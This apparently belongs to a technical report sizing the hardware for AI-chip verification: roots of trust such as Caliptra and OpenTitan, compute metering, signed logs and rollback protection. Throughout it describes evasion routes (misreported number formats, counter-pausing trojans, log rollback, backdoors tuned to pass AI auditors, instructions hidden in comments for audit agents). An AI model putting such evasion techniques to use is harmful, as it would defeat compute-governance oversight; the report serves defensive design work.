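Most of the Caliptra bugs are probably accidents rather than trojans. They are familiar mistakes, such as a forgotten check or a secret left in memory, and anyone who reads the public code could find and exploit some of them. Someone planting a trojan would usually want a flaw that nobody else could use. But an insider could disguise a back door as a forgotten check, and a reviewer could not determine the intent from the code alone.

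### Whether AI auditing makes small size less important

AI makes it much cheaper to read a large module. At $8 per thousand lines, scanning 370,000 lines, ten times the size of Caliptra's core firmware, would cost about $3,000. Assuming a consultant costs $2,000 a day, NCC Group's 30 person-days would have cost $60,000, about as much as 20 such scans. Developers can also scan every change before they accept it. Three root-of-trust projects used Mjolnir on more than 800 proposed changes in four months, and similar scans could cover the updates that a verification module receives between formal evaluations.

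EDK II is the open-source code that most hardware makers use to build boot firmware for PCs and servers. In 2026, AI models at Google and Anthropic independently found a flaw in it that people had missed since 2008, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unapproved operating system with Secure Boot still on. An earlier disclosure, in January 2024, covered nine other flaws in the same package but not this one.

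On the other hand, a larger module has more bugs for a scan to miss. One Argon scan missed 17 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware. At the same bug density and miss rate, a scan of a module ten times the size would miss about 170. To miss only 17, the miss rate would have to fall from 50% to 5%. Better models and repeated scans may achieve that, but attackers can use them too and may need only one bug.

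Fixing bugs also takes longer than finding them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 AI-found flaws to software maintainers, who had patched 629. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the EDK II fix could take months to reach machines in use. A manufacturer cannot patch ROM or RTL in a finished chip. AI auditing is therefore a better reason to accept extra updatable firmware than extra ROM or circuitry. It also does not reduce the work of inspecting the silicon for trojans.

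Code from a distrusted manufacturer would be harder to audit than the code in any of these projects. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code contains nothing meant to manipulate the agents, such as instructions hidden in comments, and that the company supplying the AI model is trustworthy. Inspectors could delete the comments before a scan and run an open-weight model on their own computers, which Mjolnir supports. A manufacturer could still test its back doors against the same public models and keep only those the models missed.

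## How much roots of trust grew when functions were added

Caliptra and OpenTitan are both in their second hardware generation, and each project has published sizes from before and after it added functions. Most of the source code and many of the engineers carry over between versions, so comparing them shows the effect of added functions more clearly than comparing two unrelated designs would. But each major version added several things at once, usually on a newer manufacturing process, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one change.

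### Caliptra from 1.0 to 2.1

Caliptra's founders wanted a small block, so they left out firmware recovery, TPM functions and transfers of ownership. SemiAnalysis's *Caliptra – First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips*, an article from around the 2022 launch, reports that an engineer on the project expected the block to take up well under 1 mm² on a 7-nanometre process. In the same article, Bryan Kelly of Microsoft warned that security hardware tends to gain extra features until "you have this bloat on a security technology."

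The engineer was right about version 1.0, which covered identity, measurement and attestation. CHIPS Alliance synthesised it in October 2023 at 337,088 square micrometres (µm²), about a third of a square millimetre. Memory took up 71% of that area.

Caliptra 1.1 fixed bugs and sped up signature checks. CHIPS Alliance reports that it takes up 5% more logic area than version 1.0 and the same memory area. Version 1.2 let Caliptra check measurements against a signed list. CHIPS Alliance describes that feature as firmware only, so it should have added no gates.

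The large changes to Caliptra came in 2025. Version 2.0 added quantum-resistant signatures, a way to load firmware through a recovery interface, a fuse controller and the second microcontroller (the MCU). Version 2.1 added quantum-resistant key exchange and OCP LOCK, which manages storage keys. By then Caliptra had recovery and ownership transfer, two of the features its founders had left out.

Every main memory in the core doubled between 1.0 and 2.1, as successive versions of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* show:

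| | Caliptra 1.0 | Caliptra 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ROM | 48 KiB | 96 KiB |
| Instruction memory | 128 KiB | 256 KiB |
| Data memory | 128 KiB | 256 KiB |
| Mailbox | 128 KiB | 256 KiB |
| Kinds of cryptographic accelerator | 4 | 7 |

CHIPS Alliance still lists a 48 KiB ROM address range for 2.1, probably an uncorrected leftover. The firmware may have grown less than the doubling in memory suggests, because designers tend to choose round memory sizes and may provide 256 KiB for code that slightly exceeds 128 KiB.

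Logic grew faster than memory. In April 2025, CHIPS Alliance reported 491,159 µm² for the core of version 2.0.3, excluding its ROM. Subtracting 319,147 µm² of memory leaves about 172,000 µm² of logic, 1.9 times as much as in version 1.0. The gate count grew by more than that, because the newer process fits more gates into the same area.

CHIPS Alliance does not name either process, but the memories give a rough idea of the difference. If version 2.0 already had the memory sizes of 2.1, each KiB took 30% to 38% less area than in 1.0. (The range depends on whether the 1.0 figure includes the ROM.) Assuming that logic shrank by the same proportion:

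logic growth ≈ 1.93 ÷ (0.62 to 0.70) ≈ 2.8 to 3.1 times (estimate)

By "gate" in Microsoft's total for version 2.1, Bryankel probably meant a cell, because the 2.0.3 report lists 1,559,238 cells for the core alone and the total for the whole 2.1 subsystem is only 5% higher. If so, Caliptra has well over 1.64 million gate equivalents and is larger than Earl Grey rather than slightly smaller.

### The post-quantum block

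Most of the growth in Caliptra's core came from one block, Adams Bridge, which performs ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature algorithm, entirely in hardware. CHIPS Alliance lists separate units for polynomial arithmetic, hashing and random sampling. The May 2025 release has 47,600 lines of SystemVerilog. On a 5-nanometre process, its logic occupies about 92,000 µm² and its memory about 22,000 µm².

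All the logic in Caliptra 1.0 took 89,279 µm² on a process that was probably less dense, so adding one signature algorithm took more circuitry than all of that logic. If a NAND gate occupies about 0.03 µm² on the 5-nanometre process, Adams Bridge has roughly 3 million gate equivalents (estimate). The whole 2.0.3 core would have 5 to 6 million if its process is similar.

On the same assumption, Adams Bridge makes up a little over half of the 2.0.3 core's logic and about 80% of the core's growth since 1.0. The rest of the growth includes encryption, key agreement, memory protection for the processor, an engine that moves data over the host chip's bus, and circuits for unlocking debugging. Some of these are also cryptography, so non-cryptographic functions account for less than 20% of the growth.

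Adams Bridge is large mainly because of its protection against power measurement. *AdamsBridge SCA Presentation* puts the area overhead of masking at six times. It also puts the later version of the block, which handles both signatures and key exchange, at about 3.4 times the size of Caliptra's elliptic-curve block. If masking makes the whole block six times as large:

3.4 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.6 times the elliptic-curve block (estimate)

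Without masking, the post-quantum block would then be smaller than the older elliptic-curve block. Caliptra's designers protected the elliptic-curve block mostly by making it slower, which had a negligible effect on its area. If the sixfold figure also holds for the signature-only version, about two-thirds of the growth in Caliptra's core logic since 1.0 came from protecting the new signatures against an attacker with measuring equipment.

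A verification module that signed its reports with ML-DSA would need this protection, because the owner of an AI chip physically possesses it and could forge reports if they extracted the key. The module could still do the arithmetic more compactly.

*Towards ML-KEM & ML-DSA on OpenTitan*, a 2024 design study, extends OTBN, Earl Grey's existing accelerator for public-key cryptography, instead of adding a separate block. It adds instructions that work on several numbers at once and connects OTBN directly to the hash accelerator. With these changes, ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the key-exchange algorithm that Caliptra 2.1 added, run six to nine times faster than on an unmodified OTBN. The changes increase OTBN's cell count by less than 12% and the whole design's by less than 2%.

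Twelve per cent of OTBN is about 36 kGE (estimate), roughly an eightieth of the size of Adams Bridge. The comparison favours OTBN because much of the work moves into its programs and the memory they need, and because Adams Bridge includes masking. An unmodified OTBN can already run both algorithms, but more slowly, so a designer who can accept slow signatures may be able to add a new algorithm with few new gates.

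Checking signatures is easier still because it involves no secret key. Caliptra 1.0's firmware could already verify LMS, a quantum-resistant signature scheme built from hash functions. According to OpenTitan, the first Earl Grey's boot code supports SPHINCS+, another hash-based scheme.

### Functions that brought their own hardware

Caliptra's second microcontroller and fuse controller sit outside the core, so the core's area figures exclude them. The corresponding blocks in Earl Grey give a rough idea of their size. In March 2024, Earl Grey's processor took up 193 kGE and its one-time-programmable memory controller took up 118 kGE. Two blocks of those sizes would add about 310 kGE, around a tenth of the estimate for Adams Bridge.

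The memory for these functions could be much larger than the logic. CHIPS Alliance lets integrators give the second microcontroller between 4 KB and 2 MB of working memory, plus two optional mailboxes of up to 2 MB each. Together, at their maximum sizes, these are about seven times as large as the 864 KiB main memory in the Caliptra 2.1 core. Two chips that both contain "Caliptra 2.1" could therefore differ greatly in size.

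Firmware grew as well. The MCU's ROM and protocol code alone is about a third as long as Caliptra's core firmware, so the second microcontroller may account for a larger share of the code review work than of the gates.

New functions can also bring new cryptography. According to an abstract for ICMC, a conference on cryptographic modules, Caliptra's developers added ML-KEM to make OCP LOCK quantum-resistant. In a breakdown by block, ML-KEM would count as cryptography, but the developers added it for a new function, storage key management. Any division of the growth between cryptography and new functions is therefore partly a matter of choice.

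Caliptra's developers also removed or restricted some features. Version 1.0 included a flash-memory interface that firmware could not enable and a serial port meant only for debugging, and neither appears in the peripheral list for 2.1. Since version 2.0, only Caliptra can use its hashing accelerator. The host chip used to share it, which made possible the high-risk ROM flaw that NCC Group found in 2023.

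### Earl Grey and Earl Grey 2

OpenTitan's discrete chip has grown at each stage. Open Se Cura's *Earl Grey Top Level Specification* preserves an early plan in which even the key manager was only a "stretch goal". The table compares that plan with the production chip and with Earl Grey 2, as OpenTitan describes it:

| | Early plan | Earl Grey | Earl Grey 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROM | 8 KB | 32 KiB | 192 KiB |
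| General working memory | 64 KB | 128 KiB | 192 KiB |
| Memory for CHERI | – | – | 38 KiB |
| Rewritable permanent storage | 512 KB | 1 MiB | 2 MiB |

The ROM is six times as large as it was in the first chip, although the code may not fill it. This growth matters most for review because ROM code is permanent.

CHERI is a hardware scheme that attaches limits to each pointer, the value a program uses to refer to a place in memory. OpenTitan's *CHERIoT Memory Subsystem Technical Specification* describes 65-bit pointers: 32 bits for the address, 32 for the limits and one tag bit that marks the pointer as valid. A dedicated 38 KiB memory holds the tags so that ordinary software cannot forge them. The tags for the 2 MiB of permanent storage take up 32 KiB of this memory, at one bit for every eight bytes stored.

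CHERI's extra hardware could make the firmware easier to trust, because the processor would block many memory errors that a reviewer had missed. lowRISC (2026) states that more than half of the vulnerabilities AI tools are finding in software involve memory safety. Rust's compiler gives Caliptra some of the same protection without adding gates. Neither CHERI nor Rust's compiler would catch missing permission checks.

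lowRISC expects Earl Grey 2 to have a similar die size to the first chip, thanks to a newer process, more compact code and smaller versions of some blocks. Equal area does not mean an equally large design. If each gate takes half as much area, the same die holds twice as many. Caliptra shows how large the effect can be, since the area of its core rose by only 46% between 1.0 and 2.0.3 while its logic roughly tripled.

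Die area is a reasonable guide to manufacturing cost, but it can mislead inspectors comparing chips made on different processes. If two dies are the same size, the one with smaller transistors has more places to hide a trojan, and each place is harder to image.

The change of process also alters what inspectors need to check. Earl Grey 2 stores its one-time-programmable values in the same resistive memory as its rewritable data, and a controller prevents later changes to them. Whether the keys that approve boot code stay fixed would then depend partly on the controller's logic. A trojan in that logic might be able to replace a key that was physically difficult to change in the first chip.

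OpenTitan's engineers expect to continue designing Earl Grey 2 into the first half of 2027, so its memory sizes could still change. No gate count for it appears to be public.

### What carries over to an AI verification module

In these histories, the number of added functions was a poor predictor of growth, which depended mostly on whether a function could reuse the existing processor and cryptography. Caliptra 1.2 gained a function with no new hardware, while one protected signature algorithm took about 3 million gate equivalents. A verification module would need hashing and signatures to sign its logs, but it would already have both for attestation. The move to quantum-resistant cryptography is also largely a one-time increase, so there is little reason to expect each later version to triple the logic again.

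The histories are a weaker guide to compute accounting. Almost all the functions that Caliptra and OpenTitan added work on inputs from another part of the system, such as a firmware image, a key or a command, which the root of trust can process at its own pace. A circuit that counts an AI chip's operations has to keep up with the chip as it runs, or it will miss some of them.

Such a circuit would also have to connect to the parts of the AI chip that do the computation. An AI chip contains many copies of the same processing unit, and a design might need a counter in or near each one, with wiring to collect the results. Larger AI chips would need more of this hardware, even if the block that signs the totals stayed the same size. Caliptra's area figures exclude the host chip's circuits for measuring its own firmware. A gate count for a verification module could similarly omit the counters,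 although the parties to an agreement would still have to inspect them.

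## The size of compute accounting

Compute accounting means measuring how many operations an AI chip has performed, in a form that another party can rely on. Counting operations takes very little circuitry, but the published designs range from almost no new logic to more than a hundred times the logic of Earl Grey, mainly because their designers make different assumptions about which parts of the chip the parties can trust.

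### Performance counters

Nvidia's AI chips do most of their arithmetic in tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers. Each tensor core belongs to a streaming multiprocessor (SM), a processing unit that the chip repeats many times. The H100 has 132 working SMs, and its existing performance counters record the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are busy. At Nvidia, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, use this share to estimate how close a chip comes to its peak speed:

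utilisation = share of cycles with busy tensor cores × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

Multiplying by the peak speed and the time gives a count of operations. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 peaks at 132 SMs × 4,096 operations per cycle × 1,830 MHz, or 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, one day's work would be:

0.40 × 989 × 10^12 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 operations (estimate)

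The Nvidia team tested the method on matrix multiplications of known size, correcting for the padding that software adds to fill its fixed-size blocks. The estimate was within two percentage points of the true utilisation in 95% to 100% of tests, depending on the chip and number format. The 608 real training jobs in the study averaged about 25% utilisation, and at that level a two-point error changes the count by 8%.

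The counters also revealed mistakes in the developers' figures. For one job on 288 chips, the training software reported 54% utilisation because it had overstated the size of part of the model, while the counters measured 26%. The error was unintentional, but a regulator relying on the software's figure would have recorded about twice the real amount of computation.

A developer who did want to mislead could exploit the counter, because it doesn't record the number format. An H100 performs twice as many operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a count that assumed 16-bit arithmetic would miss half the operations in an 8-bit training run. The parties could avoid this by limiting busy cycles instead of operations. The counter also omits work on the SM's ordinary arithmetic units. These are 16 times slower than the tensor cores, so hiding a training run there would waste about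 94% of the chip's capacity.

A verification module that read these counters would need hardly any new hardware. Its firmware might need eight new commands to read, add up and sign the values. Caliptra's runtime averages fewer than 125 lines per command, so eight might take 1,000 lines, about 3% of the length of its core firmware (estimate). New counters with an open design would also be small. At ten gate equivalents (GE) per bit, a 64-bit counter takes 640 GE, and putting one in each of the H100's SMs would take 84 kGE in total, or about 3% of Earl Grey's logic (estimate).

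The trusted computing base grows much more, because it now includes the counters, the wiring that carries their values and the firmware that exposes them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites a report that each Nvidia chip contains 10 to 40 small processor cores for tasks such as management and security. If each were as large as Earl Grey's processor, they would total 1.9 to 7.7 million GE, up to about three times Earl Grey's logic (estimate). Probably only some of the cores handle counter values, but an inspector could not easily tell which, because the designs are proprietary.

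A trojan of little more than 100 GE could pause a counter whenever a secret value appeared on a bus, and the module would then sign a total that was too low. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three approaches to on-chip metering. It judges existing counters the cheapest but the weakest against adversaries, because they are accessible through firmware and exist for debugging.

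*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes an even simpler measure, the number of clock cycles. Firmware would stop the chip once it had run for the number of cycles allowed by a signed licence. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which an H100 running at 1,830 MHz would use up in about six days. The licence would cap 16-bit work at about 5.4 × 10^20 operations (estimate), but a chip running at 25% utilisation would do only a quarter of that. Petrie roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months to develop and a more robust version six. The chip's manufacturer would have to sign the firmware, so this design offers little to a state that distrusts the manufacturer.

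### Thousands of small meters

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the metering from firmware into thousands of small "security blocks" spread across the AI chip. Each block controls some simple but essential step, such as sending data left or right, and works as follows:

1. At power-on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and refuses to perform its step.
2. It generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
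3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry, then raises its allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and the block stops working when it reaches zero.

Most of a block's circuitry is for checking signatures. Petrie's size estimate runs:

9,000 gates × 4 transistors = 36,000, rounded up to 40,000 transistors per block

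40,000 × 10,000 blocks = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an H100 = 0.5%

At four transistors per gate equivalent, 400 million transistors are 100 million GE, about 40 times Earl Grey's logic (estimate). One block is 10 kGE, or 0.4% of Earl Grey's logic. A reviewer would therefore have to read a design about half the size of one of Earl Grey's serial ports in March 2024.

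The repetition could also help inspectors of the finished chip. Petrie argues that an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks to use the chip freely. If a trojan had altered half of them, an inspector who examined ten at random would miss it about once in 1,000 times (estimate), provided that the alteration was visible. But inspectors would also need the layout of the AI chip itself to check that no useful path through the chip avoids the blocks.

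The 9,000-gate figure is probably too low for a real product. It comes from Wenger and Hutter's *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, which describes an 8,958 GE processor for a 163-bit elliptic curve. That curve is weaker than current US standards require for new signatures. Published designs for 192-bit curves take about 12,000 to 23,000 GE, and 10,000 blocks at the top of that range would take up 1.2% of an H100 (estimate). Speed matters much less, because a block might check only one or two licences a day. The small processor needs 285,000 clock cycles for the main step of a signature check, which would take under a millisecond at 1 GHz.

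Quantum-resistant signatures could greatly increase the size of compute accounting. Adams Bridge, the Caliptra block that handles them, has roughly 3 million GE. Masking makes the block about six times larger, but checking signatures doesn't need it, so an unmasked version would have about 0.5 million GE. Ten thousand copies would take 20 billion transistors, a quarter of an H100 (estimate). A slower circuit that only checked signatures would be much smaller, and Petrie wants only some of the blocks to be quantum-resistant.

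These blocks limit how much computation a chip can do but do not report how much it has done. Each block has a public key for checking signatures but no private key for making them, so it cannot sign a total. The authoriser could add up the licences it had issued to get an upper limit on use, but actual use could be much lower because chips lose any unused allowance when they power off. Petrie leaves to future work a signed log of the computations each block has permitted. Such a log would require a secret key in every block, and therefore protection against power measurement and other ways of extracting the key.

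### A processor that repeats part of the work

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes metering compute next to the AI chip instead of inside it. The proposal, called flexHEG, puts the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a secure processor, which Petrie and Aarne's 2025 report calls the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world. In the most ambitious version of flexHEG, the developer declares each operation as the chip performs it. The guarantee processor then reads some of the data from the chip's memory, repeats a random part of the calculation and compares the results.

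Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be fast enough to check the work of one SM in a Blackwell chip, the generation after the H100. They give Blackwell 192 SMs, and Nvidia gives its transistor count as 208 billion:

208 billion ÷ 192 ≈ 1.08 billion transistors per SM

1.08 billion ÷ 4 ≈ 271 million GE

271 million ÷ 2.47 million ≈ 110 times Earl Grey's logic (estimate)

The estimate divides the whole chip evenly among the SMs, so each gets a share of the caches, memory controllers and links. It uses four transistors per gate equivalent throughout, although that ratio does not hold for memories. It also assumes that the guarantee processor would need as many transistors as an SM to do the same work.

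The two input figures also belong to different chips. According to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, the die with 192 SMs is GB202, a graphics chip with 92.2 billion transistors. Nvidia's 208 billion is for the data-centre version, for which Pedersen and colleagues use 148 SMs. The estimate therefore depends on which pair of figures is used:

| Transistors | SMs | GE per SM (estimate) | Relative to Earl Grey's logic |
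|---|---|---|---|
| 92.2 billion (graphics chip) | 192 | 120 million | 49 times |
| 208 billion (data-centre chip) | 192, as in the flexHEG report | 271 million | 110 times |
| 208 billion (data-centre chip) | 148 | 351 million | 142 times |

The last row is the most relevant to an AI agreement. One of those 148 SMs can perform about 17 trillion 16-bit operations per second. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the peak speed of a 192-core AMD server processor as 27 trillion 32-bit operations per second. A guarantee processor that met Petrie and Aarne's target would be closer to a server processor than to today's roots of trust.

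A much smaller one might be enough. Cankaya gives the chance of catching at least one false result as:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Here *p* is the share of results that are false and *k* is the number that the verifier checks at random. The total number of results does not matter as long as it is much larger than *k*. If 1% are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. Suppose each check recomputes a single number in a matrix product, which takes 8,192 multiply-and-add steps, and Earl Grey's processor needs 100 clock cycles per step. It could do the 300 checks in about two seconds (estimate). If only one result in a million were false, the same confidence would take about 3 million checks, or nearly six hours.

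This calculation leaves out the time needed to fetch the data, which the AI chip may overwrite within a fraction of a second. Still, it suggests that the requirement to match a whole SM is meant to catch rare or brief cheating. Petrie and Aarne accept that less computing power "could be workable."

Repeating declared work also does not reveal undeclared work. A developer who wanted to exceed a compute limit would perform the declared operations correctly and leave others undeclared. To catch this, the guarantee processor would have to check that the declarations account for everything in the chip's memory, or at least everything that leaves the chip. This is largely a software problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and that creating a declaration language, a system for checking declarations and tools for translating existing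 programs would take about 24 more.

Rounding is a further difficulty. AI chips round their results after many of the steps, and the order of the steps affects the last few digits. If the guarantee processor rounded differently, it would have to accept approximate matches, and a developer could hide changes within the permitted difference. Cankaya wrote software that reproduces, bit for bit, a small language model's calculations on four kinds of Nvidia chip. The software needs a 4 GB table to imitate Nvidia's circuit for the exponential function alone, and Earl Grey's main memory holds only 128 KiB. A small guarantee processor would therefore need a large external memory or a copy of Nvidia's closed circuit.

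Cankaya uses the software to move all the checking off the chip. The owner would record a short fingerprint of each result, plus details such as the software versions and the number of inputs the chip processed together. The verifier would later repeat a random sample of the computations on ordinary server processors. With 3,200 samples, it would have a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreported 0.1% of the records. Tens to hundreds of these processors would be enough, however many AI chips the owner had. An exact comparison could also expose some undeclared work, because adding inputs to a batch usually changes the rounding.

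In principle, the hardware at the AI chip would then only have to fingerprint and sign the results, which existing roots of trust can do. But the verifier's computers would need the model's weights, which developers guard closely, whereas a guarantee processor keeps them inside the enclosure. Cankaya's software also only covers running finished models. Training uses additional steps, and some training software adds numbers in an order that changes from run to run.

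### Encrypting traffic at full speed

A guarantee processor on the chip's data path also has to handle all the data that passes through it. Encrypting data sent between enclosures would stop an attacker from reading or changing it, and the guarantee processor could decide which chips work together by controlling the keys. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and detects changes to it, takes about 75 operations per byte. They express this work as a share of an H100's computing power.

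Purpose-built circuits would be much smaller than that share suggests. The table assumes engines of 300 kGE that each process 16 bytes per clock cycle at 1 GHz:

| Traffic | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of H100 computing power | Purpose-built engines (estimate) | Relative to Earl Grey's logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network card | 100 | 0.4% (estimate) | 2.1 million GE | 0.9 times |
| PCIe, the link to the rest of the server | 128 | 0.5% | 2.4 million GE | 1 time |
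| NVLink, the fast link between AI chips | 900 | 3% | 17 million GE | 7 times |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 | 11% | 56 million GE | 23 times |

The size of compute accounting depends mainly on where the guarantee processor sits. Petrie and Aarne favour putting it on the network card, which third parties could replace without redesigning the AI chip. They want the card to encrypt at 800 or 1,600 gigabits per second, and the higher speed would need about 3.9 million GE (estimate). But NVLink traffic between neighbouring chips does not pass through the network card, so the enclosure might have to cover a whole rack.

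The engines in the table lack masking, and adding it could make them several times larger. Designers could save most of the area by encrypting nothing and letting the guarantee processor read samples from a buffer, but an attacker could then change the data after it left the enclosure. Many network cards already have encryption engines. Using those would add few gates, but the parties would have to trust the card's manufacturer.

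### Trust and totals

None of the three designs removes the need to trust the AI chip. With performance counters, the parties trust the chip to measure itself, so the module can be tiny. Embedded blocks replace that trust with circuits that the parties can review, but they take up 100 million GE and require an inspection of the chip's layout. A guarantee processor repeats some of the arithmetic, but it still relies on accurate copies of the chip's data. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake the memory readings sent to the processor over PCIe. Placing the processor on the AI chip would make this harder, but the chip's manufacturer would then have to build it.

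The other main influence on size is whether the agreement limits each chip or each training run. A limit per chip requires storing only one total, which fits in a few bytes. A large training run uses many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and adding up their reports can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. B's total of 3,000 includes A's 2,000, so if A adds B's total to its own, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

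In Petrie and Aarne's solution, each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip that could have influenced its data. It sends this list before any data, and the receiver keeps the higher count for each chip. A list of a million chips would take about 30 MB, while Earl Grey's main memory would hold fewer than 5,000 entries. In the same kind of memory, the full list would occupy about 166 million gate equivalents of area, more than all 10,000 embedded blocks (estimate). A designer would almost certainly put it in ordinary memory chips outside the guarantee processor and protect it with encryption.

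### Prototypes

In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip compute metering as "requires R&D", the third of four levels of readiness. This level is for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. The cost of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor is still an open question, according to Ansari.

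The rating is too pessimistic about the counting itself. Pedersen and colleagues used performance counters to monitor a training run on 6,144 chips for about 30 days, and the counters' averages for each job closely matched the speeds the software reported (correlation of 0.98). A count that a hostile owner or manufacturer could not falsify remains undeveloped.

Hardware prototypes exist, but none appears to have a published gate count. The 2024 flexHEG report describes a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor, and says it would not meet all the proposal's security requirements. Newer experiments measure electricity from outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses sensors from the company Amodo Design to measure the current supplied to an Nvidia H200, which is closely related to the H100.

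*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) reports measurements of the energy used by matrix multiplications. The size of the matrices gives the number of operations, so the experimenters could calculate the energy per operation without a hardware counter. A verifier could divide a data centre's energy use by the lowest plausible energy per operation to get a ceiling on the number of operations. The ceiling would be loose if the chips spent much of their energy on other things, or if the owner could use a more efficient number format than the verifier had tested. But the power sensor would add no gates to the AI chip, and the verifier could build it.

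## The size of logging and location checks

A count of operations is little use to an agreement if the chip's owner can rewrite old totals or secretly move the chip. Logging and location checks address these two problems, and both can mostly reuse a root of trust's existing circuits. Logging needs an estimated 3 to 151 kGE of new logic and location checks need 0 to 389 kGE, compared with about 2,470 kGE for all of Earl Grey's logic.

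### Hash chains

A hash chain is a list of records with a running fingerprint, called the head, that depends on every record so far. The module updates the head each time it adds a record:

new head = hash(old head, record)

A TPM extends its registers in the same way. To check the log, an inspector starts from an earlier head they trust, repeats the calculation for every record since then, and compares the result with the head the module has just signed. The two will differ if anyone has changed, deleted or reordered a record. PCs with a TPM already keep the full list of boot measurements in ordinary memory and only the registers in the TPM.

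The hash circuit already exists. Earl Grey's HMAC block takes up 32.7 kGE in OpenTitan's March 2024 report. The hash chain involves no secret, so this circuit doesn't need masking against power measurement. Only the signature on the head of the chain requires a key, and the module can use its existing attestation key.

A hash chain protects records only after the module has written them, so it would preserve a false count from the AI chip unchanged.

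### Where to keep the records

Suppose the module writes one 128-byte record a minute, which is enough for a running total of busy cycles, the clock speed, the time and a few identifiers:

128 bytes × 1,440 minutes = 184,320 bytes, or about 184 kB a day

184,320 bytes × 365 days ≈ 67 MB a year

The records would fill Earl Grey's 128 KiB main memory in 17 hours and its 1 MiB of permanent storage, which also has to hold the firmware, in less than six days. Storing a year of records in the same kind of memory as the main memory would take an estimated 372 million gate equivalents of area, 150 times the area of the chip's logic. The records therefore belong on an ordinary disk outside the module. A million chips would produce 67 TB of them a year. Only the head, which is 32 bytes long with a 256-bit hash, has to stay inside the module.

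More detailed records would quickly increase the storage needed. A separate 8-byte count for each of an H100's 132 processing units would take 1,056 bytes a minute, or 555 MB a year, but the head would still be 32 bytes.

An owner could delete the outside records. The signed head would show that some were missing, but nobody could reconstruct them from it. An agreement would therefore have to treat missing records as a violation or require the owner to send copies elsewhere as records accumulate.

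Checking one record in a chain requires hashing every record since the last trusted head. If the module signs a head every day, that is at most 1,440 records. A hash tree instead combines records in pairs, then the resulting hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single root. For a year's 525,600 records, about 20 hashes link any one record to the root, so the owner could show an inspector that record without disclosing the others. The module would have to store up to about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, instead of one.

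### Preventing rollback

The module has to preserve the head through a loss of power, which is harder than computing it. If the module saved the head on an external disk, the owner could copy the disk on Monday, run a forbidden job on Tuesday and restore Monday's copy on Wednesday. The old log and the old head would still match. The module therefore needs a counter that cannot go backwards.

A discrete chip can store the head and the counter in its own flash memory, but flash wears out. A 2,048-byte page has room for 51 entries of 40 bytes each, so writing one entry a minute would erase the page about 10,300 times a year. If each page survives 10,000 erasures, the firmware would have to spread the entries over at least 11 pages for the flash to last ten years (estimate). This takes only 22 KiB of flash, but it adds code for choosing the next page and for recovering if the power fails halfway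 through a write.

A module inside an AI chip probably has no flash, because manufacturers rarely offer it on the most advanced processes. It could use fuses, which nobody can reset, but burning one for every record would take about 66 kB of fuses a year. Burning one at each start-up would use only 3,650 fuses over ten years of daily restarts. The module would save the head of its log outside, signed together with the start-up count, and would reject a saved head with an old count.

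An owner could still hide work done within a session. They could save a copy of the head at noon, run a forbidden job in the afternoon, cut the power and present the noon copy, which has the right start-up count. The module can limit this by regularly sending signed heads to the other party. With hourly reports, the owner could hide at most about an hour of work, as long as the other party investigates any missing report.

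### The circuits and code for logging

The low estimate assumes that the module already has a hash circuit and somewhere safe to store the log's head. The only new logic is a 256-bit register for the head and a 64-bit counter, which take up 3.2 kGE at ten gate equivalents per bit. Firmware could keep both values in existing memory and add no logic, but a register that only the hash circuit can update protects the log from some firmware bugs.

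The high estimate gives the log its own copies of three Earl Grey blocks, so that other firmware cannot interfere with it:

HMAC 32.7 + flash controller 107.3 + always-on timer 7.6 + head and counter 3.2 ≈ 151 kGE

Seven-tenths of this is the flash controller. The estimate excludes the flash memory itself.

The firmware needs at least four commands, to add a record, read the head, sign it and restore it after a restart. At 125 lines each, roughly the rate in Caliptra's runtime, they would take about 500 lines. A fuller version might have ten commands, taking 1,250 lines, and perhaps another 2,500 lines (a guess) for managing flash, recovering from power failures and transferring records. The total of 3,750 lines would be a tenth of the length of Caliptra's core firmware.

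### Timing a reply

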